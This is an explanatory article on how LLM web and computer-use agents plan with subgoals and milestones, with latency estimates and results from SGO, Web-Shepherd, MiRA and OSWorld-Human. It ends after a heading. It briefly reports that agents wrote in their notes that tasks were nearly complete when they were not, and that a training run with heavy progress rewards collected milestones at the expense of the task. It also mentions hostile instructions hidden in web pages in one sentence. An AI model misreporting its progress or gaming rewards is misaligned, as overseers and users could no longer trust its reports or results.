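# Subgoals and milestones in LLM agents: planning during a task and what it costs in time

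## What subgoals are and why planning takes time

An LLM agent is a language model that works in a loop so that it can carry out a task over many steps. At each step, the model reads the situation and chooses an action, and the program around it, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result. For example, to return a pair of shoes to an online shop, the agent clicks "Sign in" on the home page, fills in the login form, and continues for perhaps twenty steps until the shop confirms the return.

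On a long task, an agent can get sidetracked reading help pages, or stop one screen before the end and report that it has finished. One remedy is to have it write down intermediate goals, or subgoals, check them off as it works, and revise them when something changes. This takes time because the model has to generate every plan, and usually every check, as text.

Models handle text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step, the model reads its context, which consists of its instructions, the task, the current page and the record of the task so far. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) write that record in *ReAct* as a sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oᵢ, where each o is an observation (what the agent saw) and each a is an action (what it did). At step i, the model chooses aᵢ given the whole sequence. The sequence gets longer with every step, and it is the agent's only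 memory of the task unless the harness keeps notes elsewhere.

### Goal, subgoal, milestone, plan

The goal of the shoe task is a state in which the shop has accepted the return and owes the customer a refund. A subgoal is an intermediate state, such as having the return form for the right order open on the screen. Unlike an action, a subgoal leaves the agent free to choose how to reach it. If the shop has renamed its Returns button, the agent can't carry out the action "click the Returns button", but it can still look for another way to open the form.

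A milestone is a subgoal with a test for whether the agent has reached it. A few lines of code could check "the page shows a return number", for example, but "make progress on the return" has no such test. *AdMem* (2026), a memory system for agents, instructs the model that any new subgoal should admit an "observation-based success criterion", and a separate tool closes the subgoal with a verdict on whether the agent achieved it. The part that gives the verdict is called the checker, and it may be a program, a test or another call to a model acting as judge.

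A plan is the written list of subgoals or actions that guides later steps. A plan for returning the shoes might have four lines: open the order, start the return, choose a refund to the card, download the label. A plan can also be a graph that shows how its parts depend on each other. Replanning means changing the plan during the task.

Completing every subgoal does not guarantee that the agent reaches the goal. If a plan omits the requirement that a refund go to the customer's card, the agent can complete every step and still issue store credit.

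### Older roots

Subgoals are nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, Newell and Simon (1958) described the General Problem Solver, which they had begun with J. C. Shaw the year before. The program used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something blocked that action, removing the obstacle became a subgoal, and the program applied the same procedure to it. For example, if a return form requires a login, logging in becomes a subgoal.

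Hierarchical task networks instead rely on human knowledge of how tasks break down. A person writes methods for splitting compound tasks into smaller ones, and the planner applies them until only directly executable actions remain. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) dates the idea to the planner NOAH in 1975. The methods make these planners fast, but the quality of the plans depends on how well the methods are written. In 2000 the International Planning Competition disqualified one such planner, SHOP, because poorly written domain knowledge had led it to produce plans that did not solve the problems. Researchers later debated whether supplying such knowledge was cheating.

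A landmark, by contrast, comes from the problem itself. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines it as a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan. Finding all landmarks exactly is as hard as planning, so the paper's method approximates them, then gives an existing planner a few at a time. Across eight test domains, this consistently sped up the planner FF, and it sped up another planner, LPG, in about half of them. The resulting plans were usually slightly longer. With language models, the hope is mostly for the opposite trade-off, in which some extra thinking saves steps.

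Language models made it possible to ask for a decomposition in plain words. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that first prompts the model to split a problem into easier subproblems, then prompts it to solve them in order, with the earlier answers included in each prompt. On SCAN, a test of turning commands such as "look thrice after jump" into action sequences, the GPT-3 model code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% with this method and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in writing but does not first split up the problem.

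*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) puts both stages into one prompt, which asks the model to make a plan and then carry it out. The method was meant to reduce skipped steps, which the researchers had found in 12 of 100 sampled arithmetic problems. With text-davinci-003, another GPT-3 model, average accuracy on six arithmetic tests rose from 70.4% to 72.9%. It reached 76.7% when the prompt also told the model to extract the relevant numbers and calculate carefully, so the plan alone accounts for less than half of the gain. The problems were also self-contained, so nothing changed while the model worked on them, whereas a shopping site may log an agent out halfway through a task.

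### Thinking at every step, or planning first

ReAct, a method from Yao and colleagues, handles a changing environment by letting the model think between actions. A thought is text that doesn't affect the environment but is added to the context, where later steps can use it. In the usual form of ReAct, the model reasons briefly before every action and keeps no separate plan, though a thought may sketch the next few actions. With PaLM-540B, ReAct beat agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated store.

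ReAct agents typically fail by getting stuck in a loop. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of wrong answers on a question-answering test and attributed 47% of them to reasoning errors, a category that includes repeating the same thoughts and actions. Why ReAct works is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its success on ALFWorld to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test tasks, not to interleaving thought with action. The pattern is still in use despite this criticism, and *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) lists the coding agents Claude Code and Codex among the systems built on it.

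The alternative is plan-then-execute, in which a planner writes the whole plan before the first action and an executor then works through it one item at a time (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, 2025). The prompts can be very simple. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reproduces prompts in which the planner must list numbered subtasks without carrying out any of them, and the executor then gets the original question, the context and a single subtask. The executor can be the same model, a smaller one, or ordinary code.

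Suppose the shop announces at step nine that sale items must be returned using a different form. A ReAct agent reads the notice and adjusts at step ten. A fixed plan doesn't cover this change, so the agent needs another model call to replan. Planning has the advantage when an action keeps failing. Del Rosario and colleagues point out that a ReAct agent can easily keep retrying because it looks only one step ahead. An agent with a plan and a way to revise it can consider how the failure affects the rest of the task. They also see a security benefit in planning first, because hostile instructions hidden in a web page cannot add steps to a plan that was complete before the agent opened the page. An agent that replans after reading the page loses some of that protection.

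Proponents of plan-then-execute argue that it is also faster and cheaper, since the large model runs only once or a few times and a smaller executor does the rest. This depends on the smaller executor being capable enough. If the executor is itself a ReAct agent on the same large model, which is a common hybrid, every step still needs a full call to that model, and planning adds more calls.

### Where the time in a model call goes

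A model call has two parts. In prefill the model processes the prompt, all its tokens in parallel, and stores intermediate results for each one. In decoding it writes its output one token at a time, and no token can start before the previous one is done. *A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) approximates the time of a call as

time of a call ≈ prefill time + (number of output tokens × decoding time per token)

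Prefill time grows in proportion to prompt length. Decoding time per token depends mostly on how fast the hardware fetches the model's weights and the stored results from memory. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) gives an example of 10 milliseconds per token, which is 100 tokens a second for one user.

Planning adds time to both reading the input and generating the output. The model has to generate the plan, which then stays in the context, where the model rereads it at every step. Using a model to check a milestone requires a separate call, with its own prompt to read (the milestone, the page and perhaps the recent history) and a verdict to generate.

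A model usually takes far longer to write text than to read it. Each step adds text to the end of the agent's prompt and leaves the rest unchanged, so a server that has cached its results for the earlier text only needs to process the new part. Yuan and colleagues traced Claude Code as it ran two open models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, on five sets of tasks. Between 84.6% and 99.5% of the input tokens came from the cache, and decoding, which is the writing of new tokens, took 91.0% to 98.6% of the models' time. At 100 tokens a second, a 200-token plan takes two seconds to write and very little time to reread.

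Those figures come from a server the researchers controlled. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the caching that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell with their models, using research agents with 10,000-token instructions. The best setting for each model cut the bill by 41% to 80% but the wait for the first token by only 6% to 31%. With this kind of caching, the server can reuse earlier work only up to the first point where the new prompt differs from an earlier one. If an agent keeps its plan near the top of the prompt and edits it after each subgoal, the server therefore has to process everything below the edit again. A checker with different instructions, or on a different model, cannot reuse the executor's cache at all.

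An agent with no explicit plan may still plan a good deal. Reasoning models write "thinking" tokens before they act, and in the traces of Yuan and colleagues these made up 45.8% to 67.6% of Gemma's output and 29.0% to 40.7% of Qwen's. A separate planner adds to this planning.

The rest of a step is spent waiting for a page to load, a search to return or a program to finish. *SPORK* (2026) explains that the ReAct loop runs strictly in series, because the model cannot continue until the result arrives. The share of time spent waiting varies a great deal. In half of the applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), the parts outside the language model dominated the running time. A plan that avoids a few page loads saves more time when pages are slow.

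### When a plan pays for itself

A small model of the time makes the trade easier to see. Let t be the average number of seconds per step, including the model call and the waiting, and let N be the number of steps. An agent without a plan takes

N·t

seconds. A planning agent first spends P seconds on its plan. It then takes N′ steps, with c seconds of checking at each, for a total of

P + N′(t + c)

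The numbers for the shoe task are invented. The model needs one second to read its prompt and writes 100 tokens a second. At each step it writes 300 tokens and waits two seconds for the page to load, so t = 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 seconds. A check takes one second of reading and two seconds to write 200 tokens, so c = 3. Planning takes one second of reading and nine seconds to write 900 tokens, so P = 10. The bare agent needs 20 steps, while the planning agent needs 14 because it makes fewer mistakes.

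| | Bare agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | none | 10 s |
| Steps and checks | 20 × 6 = 120 s | 14 × (6 + 3) = 126 s |
| One attempt | 120 s | 136 s |
| Success rate | 50% | 65% |
| Time per success | 240 s | about 209 s |

The planning agent is slower per attempt, even though it takes six fewer steps. Skipping those steps saves 36 seconds, but the 14 checks take 42 and the plan takes another 10. To be faster on a single attempt, the agent would have to finish in 12 steps (118 seconds) or check less often. With four milestones and one check at each, the attempt takes 10 + 84 + 12 = 106 seconds, provided that the agent still needs only 14 steps when its mistakes go unnoticed for longer.

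The planning agent in the table makes up for its longer attempts through its success rate, the share of tasks in which it meets the final goal. If every attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, an agent needs 1/s attempts on average, so the time per success is the time per attempt divided by s. The plan makes each attempt about 1.13 times as long (136/120), so it reduces the time per success if it raises the success rate from 50% to more than about 57%. If the plan saved no steps, each attempt would take 190 seconds and the success rate would have to exceed 79%.

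Both assumptions behind that division can fail. Someone or something has to notice a failure before the agent can retry, so an agent that wrongly reports the shoes as returned will not get another attempt. Retries are also often far from independent. If the agent cannot see the shop's return button on the first attempt, it probably won't see it on the fifth. Some errors, like accepting store credit, may be impossible to undo.

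The division also treats failed attempts as no longer than successful ones, which is generous to agents that don't know when to stop. Allowing for the difference, the time per success becomes

time of a success + ((1 − s)/s) × time of a failure

If the bare agent's failures last 300 seconds, its time per success rises from 240 seconds to 420. Long failures are common enough to affect the statistics. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) attributes the slowest requests mainly to agents that make no progress and keep issuing calls. On ADE-Bench, a set of data-analysis tasks, Yuan and colleagues saw Gemma4-31B average 108.8 steps a task with thinking switched off, and 786 in the worst case. Of its 2,757 attempts to edit a file, 95.4% failed, but it kept trying. With thinking switched on, the same model averaged 18.0 steps. The extra writing saved many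 steps, but most of the saving seems to come from avoiding repeated failed edits, and the gap for Qwen was much smaller. A milestone test that halted such a run early would save time that the simple formula doesn't count.

The sizes of P, c and N′ depend on the agent's design. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) began their design with questions that apply to any agent that plans: where its subgoals come from, how reliable they are, and how it can use them without prohibitive delay or too much added context. Reliability depends in turn on the checker, since a bad one will mark a subgoal as reached when it wasn't.

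## A web agent that checks its milestones at every step: Google DeepMind's SGO

Wang and colleagues published SGO, short for "subgoal-oriented", in March 2026. They designed it to avoid one kind of failure, where an agent gets partway through a web task and then repeats itself without making progress. SGO writes a short list of milestones at the start of a task, then checks the list at every step and marks what it has done.

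They tested it on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, the shop's administration pages, a Reddit-style forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and a map. In one task, the agent must give the grand total of an invoice, and in another it must post a request for running shoes under $100. An agent passes only if its answer, or the state it leaves the site in, satisfies the benchmark's rules.

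### Where web agents get stuck

The researchers first sorted existing agents' failures into four groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the record of each failed run and applied a fixed set of rules in order. If the agent had ended the run itself with a wrong result, the model labelled the run a wrong termination. Otherwise, if the agent's last few actions were identical or a short series of actions kept repeating, it labelled the run stuck midway. The third group covered runs in which the agent hardly attempted the task, or reached the right page but didn't finish, and the fourth covered everything else. The automatic labels matched human labels on 37 of 40 runs.

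Getting stuck was the most common failure for all three agents examined, at 42% to 49% of runs. The agents were Gemini 2.5 Pro, the much smaller open model Gemma 3 12B, and Gemma after supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on recorded demonstrations. Elsewhere the paper gives the fine-tuned model's rate as about 33%, so the range may not hold for that model. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in 48.4% of all runs, or nearly two-thirds of its failed runs. Looping may be more common than these figures suggest, because an agent that loops for a while and then gives a wrong answer counts as a wrong termination.

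The analysis also compared each run with successful runs to find the step where it first went wrong. In one task, the agent had to locate on the map a Pennsylvania college where the television series *The Chair* was filmed. At step three it opened the Wikipedia page of a 2007 film with the same title, and it never recovered. A milestone like "find the right page for the series" might have caught this mistake, if the checker could tell the two pages apart.

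### Four subgoals and a row of zeros and ones

SGO starts with one planning call, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the task and a screenshot of the first page. The published prompt requires exactly four high-level subtasks. The researchers also gave the model two worked examples for each kind of site, shuffled so that the model would not just copy a pattern. For the invoice task, the subgoals are to go to the invoices section, search for the invoice number, open the details and find the total.

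A fixed number of subgoals keeps the plan short, so writing it takes little time. But the subgoals can differ greatly in size. One forum task is to like every submission by a certain user. The third subgoal is to like the first post, and the fourth is to like all the other visible posts. After one like, the agent has completed three-quarters of its list, with perhaps dozens of posts to go. Posts further down the page may not be visible, so the agent could complete the whole list and still fail.

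At each step, the agent looks over its past actions and screenshots and asks itself three things: which milestones it has reached, whether the current one is complete, and which ones remain. It records the answers as a vector, a row of zeros and ones:

z = (z₁, z₂, …, z_K)

Here K is the number of subgoals, and z_k is 1 if the agent has completed subgoal k. The agent then uses the row as part of the context for choosing its next action. If a milestone still has a zero, the agent looks for actions that would complete it. Wang and colleagues call this replanning, though they don't describe a stage where the agent rewrites the subgoals.

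Their worked example is a GitLab task: check the to-do list, review it and open the first item. The four subgoals are:

1. Open GitLab and log in to the right account.
2. Go to the To-Do page.
3. Review the list of active items.
4. Open the first item.

The record shows that the agent opened GitLab's address, clicked the To-Do icon and landed on the page "/dashboard/todos", so it marks the first two subgoals as complete, which gives (1, 1, 0, 0). The page shows a list of items, and the agent went through them in its last piece of reasoning, so it marks the third subgoal too, which gives (1, 1, 1, 0). For the fourth, it finds a link labelled "#1534 404 for many URLs", element 20 on the page, and decides to click on it.

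Some of these subgoals are much easier to verify than others. A few lines of code could confirm the second from the page's address and the fourth from the page that opens, but nothing outside the model can confirm that it has "reviewed" a list. The agent also marks the first subgoal complete when it opens the site, although that subgoal includes logging in. This does no harm on WebArena-Lite, where the test set-up restores the logins beforehand, but on a real site the agent could mark the subgoal complete before it has logged in.

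The checker is the same model as the agent and reads the same record, so whatever misleads it into a wrong action can also lead it to mark a milestone incorrectly. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in GPT-5.5 agents, based on a human review of their failed runs on the same 165 tasks. After every action, these agents compared the result with the intended one and updated their notes on progress, obstacles and next steps. In some failed runs, they wrote that the task was nearly complete when they had missed a click, left a form unsaved or never given their answer. Some developers of coding agents use a separate evaluator to avoid similar errors.

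### How well the milestones predict success

Wang and colleagues checked whether completing the subgoals is related to succeeding at the task by comparing the known outcomes of a set of runs with the subgoals completed in each run.

One way to use the subgoals is as a gate: predict success if the agent completed all of them, and failure otherwise. Precision is the share of predicted successes that really were successes, and it came to 0.79. Recall is the share of real successes that the rule predicted, and it was only 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

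F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.68

The unrounded ratios are consistent with 63 successful runs and 48 runs that completed every subgoal, 38 of which succeeded. If those counts are right, 25 runs succeeded without completing every subgoal. For example, an agent that spots the right invoice on the first page doesn't need to search for its number, so it can skip the second subgoal and still succeed.

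The other way is to use the subgoals as a gauge, by taking the fraction completed as a progress score:

s = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / K

The researchers report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.84 for this score. This means that a randomly chosen successful run has an 84% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They also report a Kendall's tau of 0.46, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of runs that the score and the outcome rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, usually with a correction for ties. With only two outcomes and a few possible scores, many pairs are tied, so 0.46 reflects a stronger relationship than it might appear to. The success rate also rose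 with every additional subgoal completed.

So the milestones are decent for measuring progress but poor as requirements. An agent that had to complete each one before moving on would waste steps on milestones it didn't need, and a harness that accepted only complete lists would reject 40% of the successes. If the milestones are used only to measure progress, skipping an unnecessary one just lowers the score by a quarter.

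These figures somewhat overstate how well the subgoal scores work, even as a gauge. The last subgoal is often nearly the same as the goal itself ("submit the post"), so a score that includes it will naturally track success. The runs also came from a Gemma model that the researchers had trained with rewards for completing subgoals, whereas SGO runs on Gemini. Finally, the scores describe finished runs, but an agent that is stuck in a loop at step eight needs to know it then. The paper has no test of how well the row of zeros and ones predicts the outcome at that point.

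### A checklist with a trained judge

Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) had already used a checklist on the same benchmark in *Web-Shepherd*, but with a separate model as the checker. They trained Web-Shepherd, a small model with 3 or 8 billion parameters, to first write a checklist of subgoals for the task and then score the agent's options against it. At each step, the agent proposes five actions, and the harness carries out the one with the highest score.

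For each of the L items on the list, the model judges whether the action would leave it complete ("Yes"), under way ("In Progress") or neither. The score is the average

r = (1/L) × Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

where P is the probability that the model gives to each verdict. An action can therefore earn partial credit for a subgoal that it advances without completing. The judgment also comes before the action, which matters when a mistake is costly. Kim and colleagues give the example of plane tickets: an agent can't make eight non-refundable bookings and keep the best.

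With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the 8-billion-parameter judge raised the success rate on WebArena-Lite from 23.6% to 34.5%. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 31.5% to 39.4%. Most of the gain seems to come from training the judge, though. When plain GPT-4o-mini judged its own proposals without a checklist, success fell to 15.8%, well below the rate with no judge. Adding a checklist raised it to 24.2%.

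This is the cleanest measurement of a checklist's effect in either paper, since the judge, the agent and the search were the same in both runs. Adding the checklist raised success by 8.5 points, but the judge had lowered it so much that the agent finished only 0.6 points above its score when working alone. The checklist couldn't make up for the judge being worse at the task than the stronger GPT-4o. When the same untrained judge guided that model with the checklist, success fell from 31.5% to 26.7%.

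Web-Shepherd's checklists sometimes include features that the site lacks, such as a filter, and it may give a low score to a scroll that would have brought the answer into view. Running it costs about a tenth as much as using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. But the agent still has to write five proposals at each step, and the judge has to read the page and write feedback on each one.

SGO's marks, like those of trained judges of this kind, come from a model's reading of a page. The main difference is that nobody trained SGO's model specifically for the job. The contrast is therefore less sharp than Wang and colleagues suggest when they criticise trained judges as slow, noisy and open to exploitation, and present explicit milestones as verifiable.

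### What SGO gained

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 23.0% of the WebArena-Lite tasks (about 38) on its own and 32.1% (about 53) with SGO. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Wang and colleagues give for each site. Their site totals add up to only 155 of the 165 tasks, and the other ten seem to include one success in each column.

| Site | Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With SGO |
|---|---|---|---|
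| GitLab | 30 | 9 | 15 |
| Shop | 45 | 6 | 13 |
| Shop administration | 35 | 12 | 13 |
| Map | 26 | 4 | 6 |
| Forum | 19 | 6 | 5 |
| All | 165 | 38 | 53 |

Thirteen of the fifteen extra successes come from GitLab and the shop. On the forum, SGO completed five tasks, down from six, but a difference that small could easily be luck.

Luck also affects the total. If the two agents had worked on separate random samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.9 points. The gain of 9.1 points is 1.9 times that, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But both agents attempted the same tasks, so the right test uses only the tasks where one succeeded and the other failed. Gan and colleagues ran such a test on their own agents, comparing runs with and without a written guide to each task. Agents succeeded on 20 tasks only with the guide and on 14 only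 without it. If the guide made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 39% of the time.

The SGO paper gives the totals but not the number of tasks that switched. If 35 had switched, about as many as in that comparison, the split would be 25 to 10, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. If the two sets of results were unrelated, about 67 tasks would have switched, and the probability would be nearer 9%. The gain is probably real, but one comparison on 165 tasks gives only a rough idea of its size.

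The benchmark's scoring adds to the uncertainty. When people reviewed GPT-5.5's failed runs, they found 9 to 14 real successes in each set of 165 tasks that the automatic evaluator had rejected, often because of the answer's format. That is 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points, nearly as much as SGO's gain. In one case, the official scores showed an agent completing fewer tasks with a limit of 25 steps (43) than with a limit of 15 (49). After correction, the counts were 57 and 58. A method could therefore move an agent's score by several points just by changing how the agent words its answers.

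Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Wang and colleagues report a score of 13.9% for GPT-4o on WebArena-Lite, while Kim and colleagues report 31.5% before adding any checklist. This gap between two harnesses running the same model is about twice as large as the gain from SGO.

Runs that got stuck midway, the failure SGO was designed to reduce, fell from 48.4% to 39.9%, while wrong terminations rose from 9.5% to 12.0%. These percentages fit totals of 126 and 158 runs, not 165, and the standard error of the fall is about 6 points. Getting stuck was still by far the most common failure. The researchers say wrong terminations rose because the agent now gets far enough to end a task wrongly, but the totals are also consistent with the agent marking its last milestone too early and stopping.

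The subgoal prompt may have given SGO help that the plain agent didn't get. One of its worked examples is the task about *The Chair*, and the example answer specifies the 2021 television series, the detail that the agent in the failure analysis got wrong. If that task counted towards the score, SGO had part of the solution in its prompt. A few overlaps like this would not account for fifteen tasks, but the prompt has worked examples for every site. These also show the planner how the sites are laid out, and some of the gain may come from that.

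### How much thinking it takes

The researchers varied the agent's thinking budget, the number of tokens Gemini can use for reasoning before it answers. With 256 tokens a step, SGO completed 24.3% of the tasks and took about 6.5 seconds a step. With 8,192, it completed about 32.5% and took about 19 seconds a step. Doubling the budget to 16,384 lowered the success rate to about 26%. The researchers suggest that extra reasoning eventually stops helping, but with 165 tasks, the drop could be partly due to chance, even averaged over three repeats.

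They also tried automatic allocation, in which the model decides for itself how long to think at each step. That gave 32.1% at 16.7 seconds a step, and these are the settings behind SGO's main result. The paper describes this as "significantly lower latency" than the best fixed budget. It is 2.3 seconds less on about 19, or 12%, and the times come from just 25 tasks at each setting. Compared with the smallest budget, each step takes about two and a half times as long. The paper says that the model saves its thinking for steps where it is unclear whether a milestone is complete, but gives no breakdown by step to show this. (Other researchers have trained agents to choose when to plan, instead of leaving it to the model's general habits.)

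Users wait for a finished task, but the paper reports time per step, so the table below assumes, for illustration, that every run takes 15 steps. The last column gives the time per success, calculated as in the shoe example, with the same assumptions about retries.

| Thinking budget | Success rate | Time per step | Time per 15-step attempt | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 24.3% | 6.5 s | 98 s | about 400 s |
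| 8,192 tokens | 32.5% | 19 s | 285 s | about 880 s |
| Automatic | 32.1% | 16.7 s | 251 s | about 780 s |

By this measure the extra thinking isn't worth the time. The agent with automatic allocation would have to finish in fewer than eight steps, against 15 for the agent that barely thinks, to have a lower time per success. It may well take fewer steps, since it spends less time stuck in loops, but cutting them by half seems unlikely. Thinking longer is easier to justify when a failure would have serious consequences or go unnoticed.

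All three rows describe an agent with the checklist. The paper doesn't report a matching set for Gemini without it, or the thinking budget behind the plain agent's 23.0%, so it's hard to tell how much the checklist itself contributed. If plain Gemini had a small budget, nearly all of the gain could come from thinking longer, because SGO with 256 tokens beat it by only 1.3 points. If plain Gemini was already thinking without a limit, then the checklist did produce the gain, and with 256 tokens it even made up for a large cut in thinking. Telling these apart would require running the agent with and without the checklist at both a small and a large budget.

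Another study offers some evidence that keeping explicit track of progress helps a weak model. When Gan and colleagues added their checks and notes to Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, it completed 31 tasks instead of 23 with the same limit of 25 steps. That comparison doesn't control for thinking either, since the model generates the checks and notes as extra text at every step.

### Milestones as training rewards

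An agent could avoid these delays if it learned from milestones in training and then worked without a checklist. Wang and colleagues tried this with a second method, MiRA, which uses reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions that earned rewards more likely. Normally the only reward comes at the end of a successful run, so an agent that does nine things right and the tenth wrong learns nothing from the nine. MiRA adds a reward for progress. The researchers gave each step of a successful run a progress label that rises in a straight line from one milestone to the next. If there are three milestones, and the agent reached the first at step 2 and the second at step 4, its progress at step 3 is halfway between ⅓ and ⅔, or 0.5. A second model, P, learned to predict these labels from the page and the actions so far. The reward at each step then became

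r′ = r + α × [P(next state) − P(current state)]

where r is the reward for completing the task and α sets how much progress counts. The best value was 0.3. At 0.8, the success rate on validation tasks was 25.5%, lower than the 30.9% with no progress reward at all, because the agent learned to collect milestones at the expense of the task.

MiRA raised Gemma 3 12B's score on WebArena-Lite from 30.9% after supervised fine-tuning to 43.0%, well above that of the much larger Gemini with its checklist. It also cut stuck runs from about 33% to about 21%, though wrong terminations rose to about 31%. Without the progress reward, the same training levelled off at about 35%, so the milestones account for roughly eight of the twelve points. In use, the trained agent receives only the task, its past actions and the current page, and has no checklist to write or update. The extra work happens during training,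 when Gemini 2.5 Pro has to check the subgoals at every step of the practice runs.

Some environments don't need a model to detect milestones. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes BEACON, which uses simple rules to detect milestones from changes in the environment, such as the agent picking up an object or finishing heating it. BEACON divides each run at its milestones and rewards every action in a completed segment, with larger rewards for actions closer to the milestone. It also compares an action only with those in other runs that reached the same milestone, so a mistake near the end doesn't count against good work at the start. On ALFWorld's longer household tasks, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, succeeded on 92.9% with BEACON and 53.5% with GRPO, a standard method that rewards only the final result. Between 39% and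 47% of the GRPO attempts reached at least one milestone and then failed, so they received no reward for that progress. BEACON's result may not carry over to ordinary websites, where a milestone such as reviewing a to-do list is harder to verify than heating a potato.

### Where web agents stand now

Gemini 2.5 Pro and most of the other models in these experiments are well behind the current ones. On the full WebArena, which has 812 tasks, the first GPT-4 agent scored 14.4% and people scored 78.2%, according to Steel's *WebArena* page. The highest score Steel lists is 74.3%, from February 2026, by WebTactix running on the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. A well-designed harness can also help a small model a lot. *WebChallenger* (2026) reports 56.3% with a small open-weight model. Scores on the original benchmark are not fully reliable, because its crude text matching misjudged some answers. *WebArena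 Verified* audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced that text matching.

The newest test of this kind, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., November 2026), has 300 tasks across 20 web applications. Some tasks require the agent to listen to audio or watch video. GPT-6.1 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, tied for first at 62.3%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, reached 60.7% in a third coding harness, OpenCode. The best models tested in a plainer browser harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma4 31B, reached only 30.3%. Both the models and the harnesses differ, so these results don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

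Kerboua and colleagues also use milestones, but to grade agents. People wrote a few criteria for each task and arranged them in a graph, so that failing one also fails any that depend on it. A run succeeds only if it meets every criterion, a kind of strict requirement that worked badly for SGO's subgoals. To avoid rejecting valid alternatives, the graders usually try several checks in turn. A program checks the state of the site or the answer, then pattern rules check the pages visited and actions taken. If neither finds the criterion satisfied, a model reads the whole run. A benchmark has time for these checks because no user is waiting for the agent to act.

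A checklist like SGO's would probably no longer add nine points to one of these models. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) warns that gains from add-ons to weaker models may shrink or disappear as models improve. Agents still get stuck in loops, though. Repeated scrolling, unfinished searches and premature answers were among the most frequent faults in the 102 failed GPT-5.5 runs that Gan and colleagues examined. Agents have also been getting faster without losing accuracy. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, with an updated Codex harness, completed tasks from the Mind2Web web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as its existing set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol.

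## Where a computer-use agent's time goes: OSWorld-Human

Wang and colleagues reported one figure for the time an SGO step takes, without separating choosing an action from checking the milestones. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) timed each part of a step for two agents that operate a whole desktop computer by looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. An agent took 12 minutes to double the line spacing of two paragraphs, a task the researchers estimated would take a person with basic computer skills under 30 seconds.

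The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. The researchers timed the agents on a standard subset of 39 tasks. For all 369, they also wrote down the fewest actions a person would need, to see how many of an agent's steps were unnecessary.

### One step, call by call

Agent S2, running on GPT-4.1, begins with a single retrieval call. It looks up similar tasks in a local database, and on the web if it has a search engine, and uses the results in a high-level plan. Each step then has five stages:

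1. The harness takes a screenshot.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the screenshot and the history of the task, and describes the next action in words, such as "click the Save button". The researchers call this planning.
3. A smaller vision model finds the button and returns its coordinates, which is known as grounding.
4. The harness clicks at those coordinates.
5. GPT-4.1 reads the new screenshot and judges whether the action had the intended effect. This is the reflection call, and the next planning call uses its verdict.

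GTA1, running on o3, has no retrieval or reflection. At each step it makes four parallel planning calls, each proposing an action, and repeats any call that fails to produce a valid one. A judge, also o3, picks one proposal, a small model grounds it, and the harness carries it out. GTA1 therefore compares possible actions before taking one, much as Web-Shepherd does, whereas S2 checks each action afterwards.

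The table shows the average share of a task's time that each stage took. The S2 column adds up to about 97%.

| Stage | Agent S2 (GPT-4.1) | GTA1 (o3) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflection | 33.6% | none |
| Judging | none | 22.5% |
| Grounding | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Retrieval | 3.1% | none |
| Screenshots and actions | 3.3% | 1.1% |

Nearly all the time goes on calls to the large model. For S2, planning and reflection together took between 76% and 96%, depending on the application. (Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey, mistakenly give that range for reflection alone.)

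### What "planning" includes

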